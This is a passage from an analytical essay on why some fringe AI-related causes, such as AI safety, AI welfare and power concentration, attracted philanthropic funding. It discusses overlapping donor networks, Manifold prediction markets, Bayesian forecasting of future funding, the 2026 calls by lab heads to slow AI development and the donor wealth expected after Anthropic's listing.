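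Frickel was also cautious about case studies, the kind of evidence used here. A case study describes one movement in detail but provides little evidence about movements in general, so he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. He was especially interested in whether new fields arrive in waves, as political protests do. One theory of protest waves is that an early movement builds networks and creates opportunities that later ones can use.

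AI causes may have formed a wave of this kind. AI safety created funders with specialist staff, training programmes that others could copy and a supply of people willing to leave ordinary careers. Longview used those programmes as models when it asked for new ones on AI welfare. The title of a 2025 LessWrong post, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, continues with a question about how people building AI welfare can avoid the same mistakes. If the later causes borrowed this much from AI safety, they succeeded partly because it did, and their success isn't independent evidence that the same method works.

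### Better AI as the common cause

A simpler explanation is that AI improved, which made every worry about it more plausible. All six causes received their first large funding in 2015 or later, after deep learning had taken off, and four of them received it in 2021 or later. Campos and Schiff describe how ChatGPT's release was followed by an influx of talent, more attention from policymakers and a rapid increase in Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy. Progress in AI also gave some donors more money to give, because their fortunes depend on AI companies.

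Rising AI capability is a good explanation for when funding arrived, but it doesn't explain well which causes received it. More capable systems also made s-risks and gradual disempowerment more plausible, yet neither attracted a large funding call. AI progress may even have hurt the cause of forecasting by making human forecasters less valuable.

Algorithmic bias does not fit well either. COMPAS scored questionnaires, and its mistakes could harm defendants without any breakthrough in AI. Ford's concern about automated decisions also predated the deep learning boom. The spread of such software among courts, employers and lenders mattered more than its sophistication.

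### The same people behind several causes

The cases may not be separate. The technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums of money. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that sustain the community, which are web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

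If this account is right, several of the six tipping factors are less independent than they look. A listing by 80,000 Hours or a hire by Anthropic may be an endorsement from another part of the community that wrote the landmark document and chose the grants, rather than from an outsider.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives METR, which tests frontier models, as an example. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it hired people who had worked for Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so even this criticism came from within the network it describes.

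The funders of the six causes overlap in a similar way. Macroscopic Ventures, under its present or earlier names, paid for most of cooperative AI, supported s-risk research and joined the first large funding call on AI welfare. One of its co-founders, David Althaus, also co-wrote the 2020 essay on malevolent rulers that preceded work on power concentration. Longview ran the first large funding calls for AI welfare and power concentration. Four of the six causes therefore developed with support from connected donors. The British and American governments paid for the institutes, and older American foundations supported most of the work on algorithmic bias. The six successes amount to roughly three independent cases, though the governments hired some of their specialists from groups that the connected donors had funded.

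This dependence is unusual even among causes that effective altruists support. A commenter under *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* estimated that the movement's donors gave $400 million to global health in 2021, when worldwide development aid for health was nearly $70 billion. That was less than 1%, and the field would have survived without them. Another commenter observed that global health and animal welfare existed before effective altruism, whereas AI safety developed within it.

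One reply to Ahmed and colleagues is that the community is too varied to dismiss as a clique. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points to members from many countries and professions, some of whom build AI systems and could lose money if governments restricted those systems. But Frazier defines membership by shared concern about AI, so almost anyone who is worried counts. A group defined that broadly is bound to be varied, and its variety doesn't show whether the people who decide on grants are equally varied.

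*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that a monoculture is dangerous and criticizes Ahmed and colleagues for not setting minimum standards for research. Its proposed code would have researchers register their plans in advance, publish negative results and let at least one independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. Outsiders could then check the findings of a close-knit group. The code would have less effect on which causes get funded, because a donor can fund careful research on one problem and still ignore another.

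Ahmed and colleagues chose to leave other communities out of their study, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than its rivals. Work on algorithmic bias has its own recurring donors in Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, which appear at successive stages. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, which Ford has funded since 2014, also complained that effective altruist donors spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views might be heard without them. The twelve cases can't be used to answer his question, because they would not include an idea that never got a hearing.

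Shared donors better explain which causes had a chance at funding than which ones became well funded. Bostrom co-wrote the brain emulation roadmap and wrote *Superintelligence* at the same Oxford institute, and the same circle of donors could read both. CERR promised far more to cooperative AI than it gave to s-risk research in 2021, although it shared the concern about suffering. The causes themselves must differ in ways that explain these outcomes, probably including the supply of affordable projects and of academics willing to do them.

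The two rival explanations also complement each other. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said that the community was still fairly small in 2022 but very well funded, and that ChatGPT then alarmed sceptics on its fringes. She doubted the subject would have won public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. The history of the British institute supports both parts of her account.

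### How other choices would change the result

The apparent importance of champions depends heavily on a few classification decisions. Forecasting was a funded field for years before its main fund closed. If it counts as a success, six of seven successes and one of five comparison cases had champions, a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. S-risk research almost meets the definition of a funded field, and counting it as a success too would lower that probability to 1%. But if champions of funded causes count only when they were in place before the first large funding, the totals are three of six successes and two of six comparison cases. A difference at least that large would arise by chance half the time.

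The order of events also depends on how each stage is defined. *Activism by the AI Community*, a 2020 review of campaigns by AI researchers, dates Russell's centre at Berkeley to August 2016 and the AI Now Institute to November 2017. If only a university centre counts as a real organisation, organisations followed the first large money in both fields. Misaligned AI's lab connection could also be dated much earlier. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's largest donor and became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind dates from 2010, so if this loose tie counts, the lab connection came before the landmark document.

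Including older cases would make hiring by frontier labs and career listings from 80,000 Hours look unnecessary, at least outside AI. Besides bioethics, Muehlhauser studied American geriatrics, environmentalism, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement. None of these needed a frontier lab, and most grew long before 80,000 Hours existed.

The boundaries between causes can also be disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and find that many people in the field talk as if it were narrower than that. On the simple view, misalignment, algorithmic bias, conflict between AI agents and the work of the government institutes all belong to one field. Most of the successes in the table would be stages in the growth of a single cause, which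 got its first organisation in 2000. AI welfare would remain separate, because it concerns harm that people might do to AI systems.

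## Whether the next funded cause can be predicted

A forecaster might try to predict which fringe cause will attract money next, or when. Whether the cause deserves the money is a separate question, since someone can correctly predict a grant programme and still think it a waste. Anyone can make a dated forecast of which cause will be funded or when, and use grant records to check its accuracy within a few years. Few people have done so, and most lists of promising causes recommend them without giving probabilities.

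### Wagner's twenty markets

One exception is *Wild animal welfare?* (Wagner, 2024), in which a hobbyist announced twenty markets about new causes on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out only if the event happens, so a share's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Most of the markets ask whether a cause will receive at least $10 million from effective altruist funders before 2030. Wagner chose that sum to mark the point where people have moved past exploratory research and are building organisations.

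At the start of 2030, Wagner will add up the public grants made since autumn 2023. Money from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund counts, but money from Elon Musk, the Gates Foundation, Peter Thiel or the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin does not, even if it pays for the right work, because Wagner wants to know how effective altruism itself will change. Wagner admits that the line is fuzzy. The examples of qualifying funders include Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, probably by mistake for the charity Founders Pledge.

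These prices come from Manifold's *Will research into digital sentience / the fundamental nature of consciousness*, Manifold's *Will mass-movement political activism for AI regulation (such as "PauseAI") get $10m+* and Manifold's *Will human intelligence augmentation / embryo selection get $10m+ from EA funders*, along with the brain emulation market:

| Cause | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
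| Mass-movement activism for AI regulation | 71% | 71% |
| Digital sentience and consciousness research | 67% | 69% |
| Countering AI propaganda | – | 60% |
| Human intelligence augmentation | – | 52% |
| New voting and democratic mechanisms | – | 43% |
| Cryonics and brain emulation | 36% | 36% |
| Space governance and settlement | – | 20% |
| Work motivated by aliens, simulation arguments and similar ideas | – | 15% |

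The May 2026 prices add up to 366%, so traders expected between three and four of these eight causes to reach $10 million.

Few people set these prices. The digital sentience market had 21 traders in May 2026, and the one on intelligence augmentation had eight. By April 2025, people had traded about 180 units of play money on activism. Manifold was giving every new user 1,000, so one newcomer could have traded more than everyone before them combined. Nobody had much to gain by correcting a bad price.

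The prices also hardly responded to news. In May 2025 Longview and its partners opened the first large funding call on digital sentience, which was about the best evidence traders could have expected. The price on Manifold was 67% the month before the call, with 18 traders, and 69% a year after it. Traders may have expected the call, but more likely very few people were following the market.

Wagner also opened a Manifold market, *Which three cause areas will get the most EA funding before 2030?*. Since exactly three can win, the probabilities should total 300%. In October 2025 they totalled 315%, which is fairly close for a market with 26 traders. Wagner had helped by betting against every option at the start, which lowered the prices from 50% to 20%. Activism led with 38%, followed by s-risks with 34%. Digital sentience had 19%, and preventing stable totalitarianism had 14%.

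A "yes" would not always show that a cause had grown. The Center on Long-Term Risk already spends about $3 million a year, so s-risk research could pass $10 million before 2030 without growing, provided most of the money comes from qualifying funders. The digital sentience market includes brain scans and some psychedelics research, so it could resolve "yes" even if AI welfare received no more funding. Wagner conceded in a reply to a commenter that $10 million is an easy bar for some causes and suggested adding markets at $50 million or $100 million.

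Other results will depend on Wagner's judgement. For example, Longview's funding call on power concentration supports work to prevent AI-enabled coups, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Wagner will have to decide whether that money went towards preventing stable totalitarianism, and the decision could determine how the market resolves.

A price can also affect the outcome it predicts. Wagner hoped that a high price for a cause with few people working on it would encourage someone to start a project. Grantmakers would then have more to fund, which would make the forecast more likely to come true. A high price could also make funding less likely by convincing a donor that others will pay. Neither effect is likely to be large with about twenty traders, but both could matter in a well-known market that used real money.

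A few staff at Longview and Coefficient Giving could settle many of these questions by approving some grants. Unless those staff trade, the market price mostly reflects outsiders' guesses about what they will do.

### 80,000 Hours' list of 2020

An older list can be checked against what was funded later. In June 2020, *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* (Koehler, 2020) described thirty issues that the charity had not made priorities, including some suggested by six of its advisers. Many of those advisers thought that 5–20% of effective altruism's resources should go to issues the movement had historically neglected. The list is therefore a fair record of what well-informed insiders thought might come next, although it was not a funding forecast.

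Many of the thirty have little to do with AI, such as voting reform and smoking in poor countries. Eight either involved AI from the start or have since become part of arguments about it:

| Entry in June 2020 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stable totalitarianism | Part of power concentration, which is at or near the threshold for a funded field |
| Malevolent actors | Also largely part of power concentration |
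| Surveillance | A priority area in Longview's call on power concentration, but not a field of its own |
| S-risks | Still small |
| Whole brain emulation | No large sum from donors worried about AI |
| Governance of outer space | Mostly exploratory |
| Recommender systems at technology companies | No large funding call seems to have followed |
| Lie detection | No large funding call seems to have followed |

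On a generous count, three of the eight entries attracted funding, but all three led to the same cause. The list also gave no dates. A reader who began working on stable totalitarianism in the summer of 2020 would have waited almost six years for Longview's call.

80,000 Hours gave surveillance as an example of a "dark horse" that might prove far more important than people thought. That was a reasonable guess, but donors were eventually drawn to a broader account of how AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. In 2020 the entry on totalitarianism mentioned surveillance, life extension and world government, but not AI.

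Four of the six causes in this history received their first large funding after the list came out. The list covered power concentration, but not cooperative AI, which received $15 million eleven months later, or government institutes to test AI models. It touched on AI welfare only in half a sentence about how spreading good values might help society decide how to treat conscious machines.

80,000 Hours has a partial defence. The list left out its existing priorities, which already included AI safety, so government testing and cooperation between AI systems could have counted as part of that. The defence is weaker for AI welfare, which is about harm to AI systems. Philosophers had been writing about AI welfare for a decade, and Open Philanthropy had published its long report on moral patienthood three years earlier.

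The advisers had many candidates to choose from. *Big List of Cause Candidates* (Sempere, 2020) collected proposals from many dozens of posts from the previous few years. Most of these proposals cannot have become funded fields, so a forecast should start by giving any particular candidate a low probability of becoming one.

### What a document or a champion adds to a forecast

Bayes' theorem describes how far a piece of evidence should shift the probability of a prediction. The shift depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the prediction is true than when it is false. The figures in the following example are invented.

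Suppose ten of 100 fringe causes will become funded fields. Before looking at any evidence, a forecaster should give each cause a 10% chance. Now suppose that 90% of the future successes and 60% of the failures have a landmark document. That makes nine successes and 54 failures, so a cause with a document has a 9 in 63 chance of success, or about 14%. A champion among funders is rarer among failures. If 80% of successes and 10% of failures have one, that makes eight successes and nine failures, so a cause with a champion has an 8 in 17 chance of success, or about 47%.

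| Evidence | Successes that have it | Failures that have it | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark document | 9 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 14% | 3% |
| Funder champion | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% | 2% |

Failing to find a document would change the forecast more than finding one. Finding one raises the chance of funding from 10% to 14%, whereas finding none lowers it to about 3%.

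A forecaster can combine the two pieces of evidence if documents and champions occur independently within each group. The odds start at 1 to 9. A document multiplies them by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%) and a champion multiplies them by 8, which gives 12 to 9, or a 57% chance. But if the document won over the champion, the forecaster would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

A champion looks like the better sign that a cause will be funded, mainly because finding one means that a funder has already started to support the cause. Outsiders often learn the champion's name from the announcement of the funding call, when there is little left to predict.

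A useful forecast has to rely on evidence available beforehand. Among the twelve causes compared earlier, three of the six successes and two of the six comparison cases had a champion before any large funding. By these proportions (50% and 33%), an early champion would multiply the odds of success by only 1.5, the same as the invented figure for documents, raising a 10% chance to about 14%. With so few cases, the true multiplier could be much higher or lower.

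The forecaster could also consider how long ago a cause's document was published. In the invented example, suppose that 90% of the successes with a document attract money within two years of publication. After two years, about one future success remains among some 55 unfunded causes with documents, so each has a chance below 2%. *Gradual Disempowerment* will have been out for two years in January 2027, so this rule would soon count heavily against it.

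The same rule would have dismissed power concentration in 2010, two years after Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. The count of years started again in 2025 with *AI-Enabled Coups*, and nobody could have known in advance that this document would be the one that mattered. Even experts can misjudge a document that is about to appear, as Karnofsky did when he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*. A forecaster can usually say more about which causes have a chance of being funded than about when the funding will come.

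### Calls to slow AI development

No laboratory paused after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. But on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

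It is hard to see how the six tipping factors could have predicted that the heads of competing companies would adopt a milder version of the cause's demand in 2026. In 2023 the cause had a well-known document in the open letter, a triggering event in the release of ChatGPT and a new campaign group, PauseAI, but no obvious champion at a large funder. A forecaster using those facts might have expected modest funding at best.

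The forecast about money would have been more accurate. PauseAI had groups in more than fifteen countries by mid-2026, but had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to PauseAI's separate American counterpart (*PauseAI US*, 2026). Humans in Control, a newer American group that wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, began in January 2026 and was still raising money later that year.

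The lab heads' statements did not quickly change this. More than two months later, on 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and needed more money within weeks. Gates founded Humans in Control and so has an interest in saying this, but the small budgets support the complaint.

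Traders had been more optimistic, giving activism a 71% chance of reaching $10 million. They could still be right, since the market has three years left. But the market doesn't measure support for a slowdown, because a protest movement for any kind of AI regulation would count and a think tank that drafted a treaty to stop AI development would not. The lab heads' statements don't count as funding either.

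Some of the money the movement has received may not qualify. The Future of Life Institute is not among Wagner's examples of effective altruist funders, and much of its wealth came from Buterin, whose own gifts Wagner excludes. The rules also exclude private donations from the leaders of a qualifying funder, even if they publicly hint that the funder approves. Political campaigns often depend on such personal gifts, so the market could resolve as "no" even if the movement became well funded.

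Donors have reasons to hesitate over funding a mass movement. It needs a simple demand, which might turn the subject into a partisan fight or attract people who oppose AI of every kind. Its results are also harder to check than those of a research project. Campaigners reply that politicians who already accept the argument will not act until voters push them. Wiblin (2026) makes a similar point in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours, noting that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet consider the issue extremely important.

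The next year or so will test the explanation drawn from the government institutes, that an event brings money quickly when people are prepared to use it. Campaign groups now have staff, volunteers and spending plans, and in September they got an event. If they are still short of money at the end of 2027, preparation and a dramatic event were not enough, at least for a cause that depends on private donors.

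### New donors after Anthropic's listing

Any pattern from the past decade comes mostly from a period when a few large funders decided which AI causes received money. That may soon change. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches the shares they give to charity.

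According to Stan, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees total about $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. One per cent of that annual giving would provide 37 fringe causes with $10 million each.

More donors would also mean more possible champions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten grantmakers each have a 2% chance of taking up a particular cause this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With 200 donors it would be 98%. The real increase would be smaller, because colleagues at one company read the same arguments and talk to one another. Support from one enthusiastic donor would also not be enough to turn the cause into a funded field.

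The new donors may not be interested in fringe causes. The nonprofits preparing for their money include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. The US treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon give to a savings programme for American children. Anthropic's public benefit fund may pay for help for workers affected by AI. Employees of an AI company might also be reluctant to fund campaigns to slow AI development, although Anthropic's chief executive has now called for a slower pace.

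It is also unclear when the money will come. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders' promises are voluntary, and the founders can withdraw them. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price in October, so the estimated value of the same promise rose by about $33 billion in less than a month, and it could fall as quickly.

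Chen asked people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that frontier labs would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person cited an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. A crash of that size would hurt the new donors and many established funders at the same time.

Wagner's twenty markets are a weaker test than they look, because a change in overall funding could affect most of them at once. If a large influx of money pushes most of the causes past $10 million, even traders who knew nothing about any particular cause could look skilled for having bet on all of them, while a crash could make the same traders look unskilled. We would therefore learn much less from these forecasts than from twenty independent ones.

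The public record may become less complete too. Some employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a person take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later. Wagner counts only public grants from recognised funders, so might miss a field funded by hundreds of private gifts.

Another person who replied to Chen wrote that AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting and could estimate the chance of a crash directly. The systems could also make consistent forecasts for hundreds of causes, which would solve the problem of having only eight traders. They would still need evidence about what individual donors are privately considering, and some donors have not yet thought about where to give.

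### MacAskill's list

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, published a newer list on 10 October 2025 in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). He argued that the movement should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He kept the movement's five established areas and added eleven. He wrote that the new areas reminded him of AI takeover or biological risk around 2014, when people were discussing those problems but few organisations existed to employ people to work on them.

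Both of the older causes later attracted large sums, so with that comparison MacAskill was not only recommending the new causes but also suggesting that at least some of them could grow in the same way. He also expected hundreds of people with AI wealth to have substantial amounts to give.

| Area that MacAskill added | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI welfare | Two large funding calls, and at or near $10 million |
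| Economic and political rights of AI systems | Partly covered by the same calls, though Longview dropped such rights from its examples in 2026 |
| AI-enabled coups | A Longview call in 2026 |
| AI for better reasoning and decisions | A call for $8–10 million, after which Coefficient Giving closed the fund behind it |
| AI-driven persuasion | No large call known, though traders gave a similar cause a 60% chance |
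| Space governance | Traders gave it a 20% chance |
| Gradual disempowerment | No large call of its own |
| S-risks | Still small |
| AI character, democracy preservation and macrostrategy | Too broad to score without further rules |

(AI character concerns the values and habits that developers should give their models. Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale choices matter most for the long-term future.)

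MacAskill should get little credit for predicting AI welfare or AI-enabled coups as causes. Longview's first funding call on digital sentience had already closed when he wrote, and 80,000 Hours had published a profile of AI-enabled power grabs that April. Gradual disempowerment, space governance and AI-driven persuasion are harder tests of his foresight, because none yet had a large funding call of its own.

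He could also influence the result. He works at Forethought, which published *AI-Enabled Coups*, and he first wrote the argument as a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate the movement. Around the same time, Forethought was trying to raise $3.9 million for work on coups, digital rights and space governance. If those areas grow, it may be because he predicted well or because he and his colleagues persuaded donors to fund them.

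MacAskill gave no probabilities or deadline, so a judge would have to set the rules. The end of 2029 would be a convenient deadline because Wagner's markets close then. A total of $10 million will probably be too easy to reach by then, so the judge should look mainly for several organisations and repeated grants from independent donors. The judge should also count any funded causes that MacAskill left out, just as the 2020 list left out cooperative AI.
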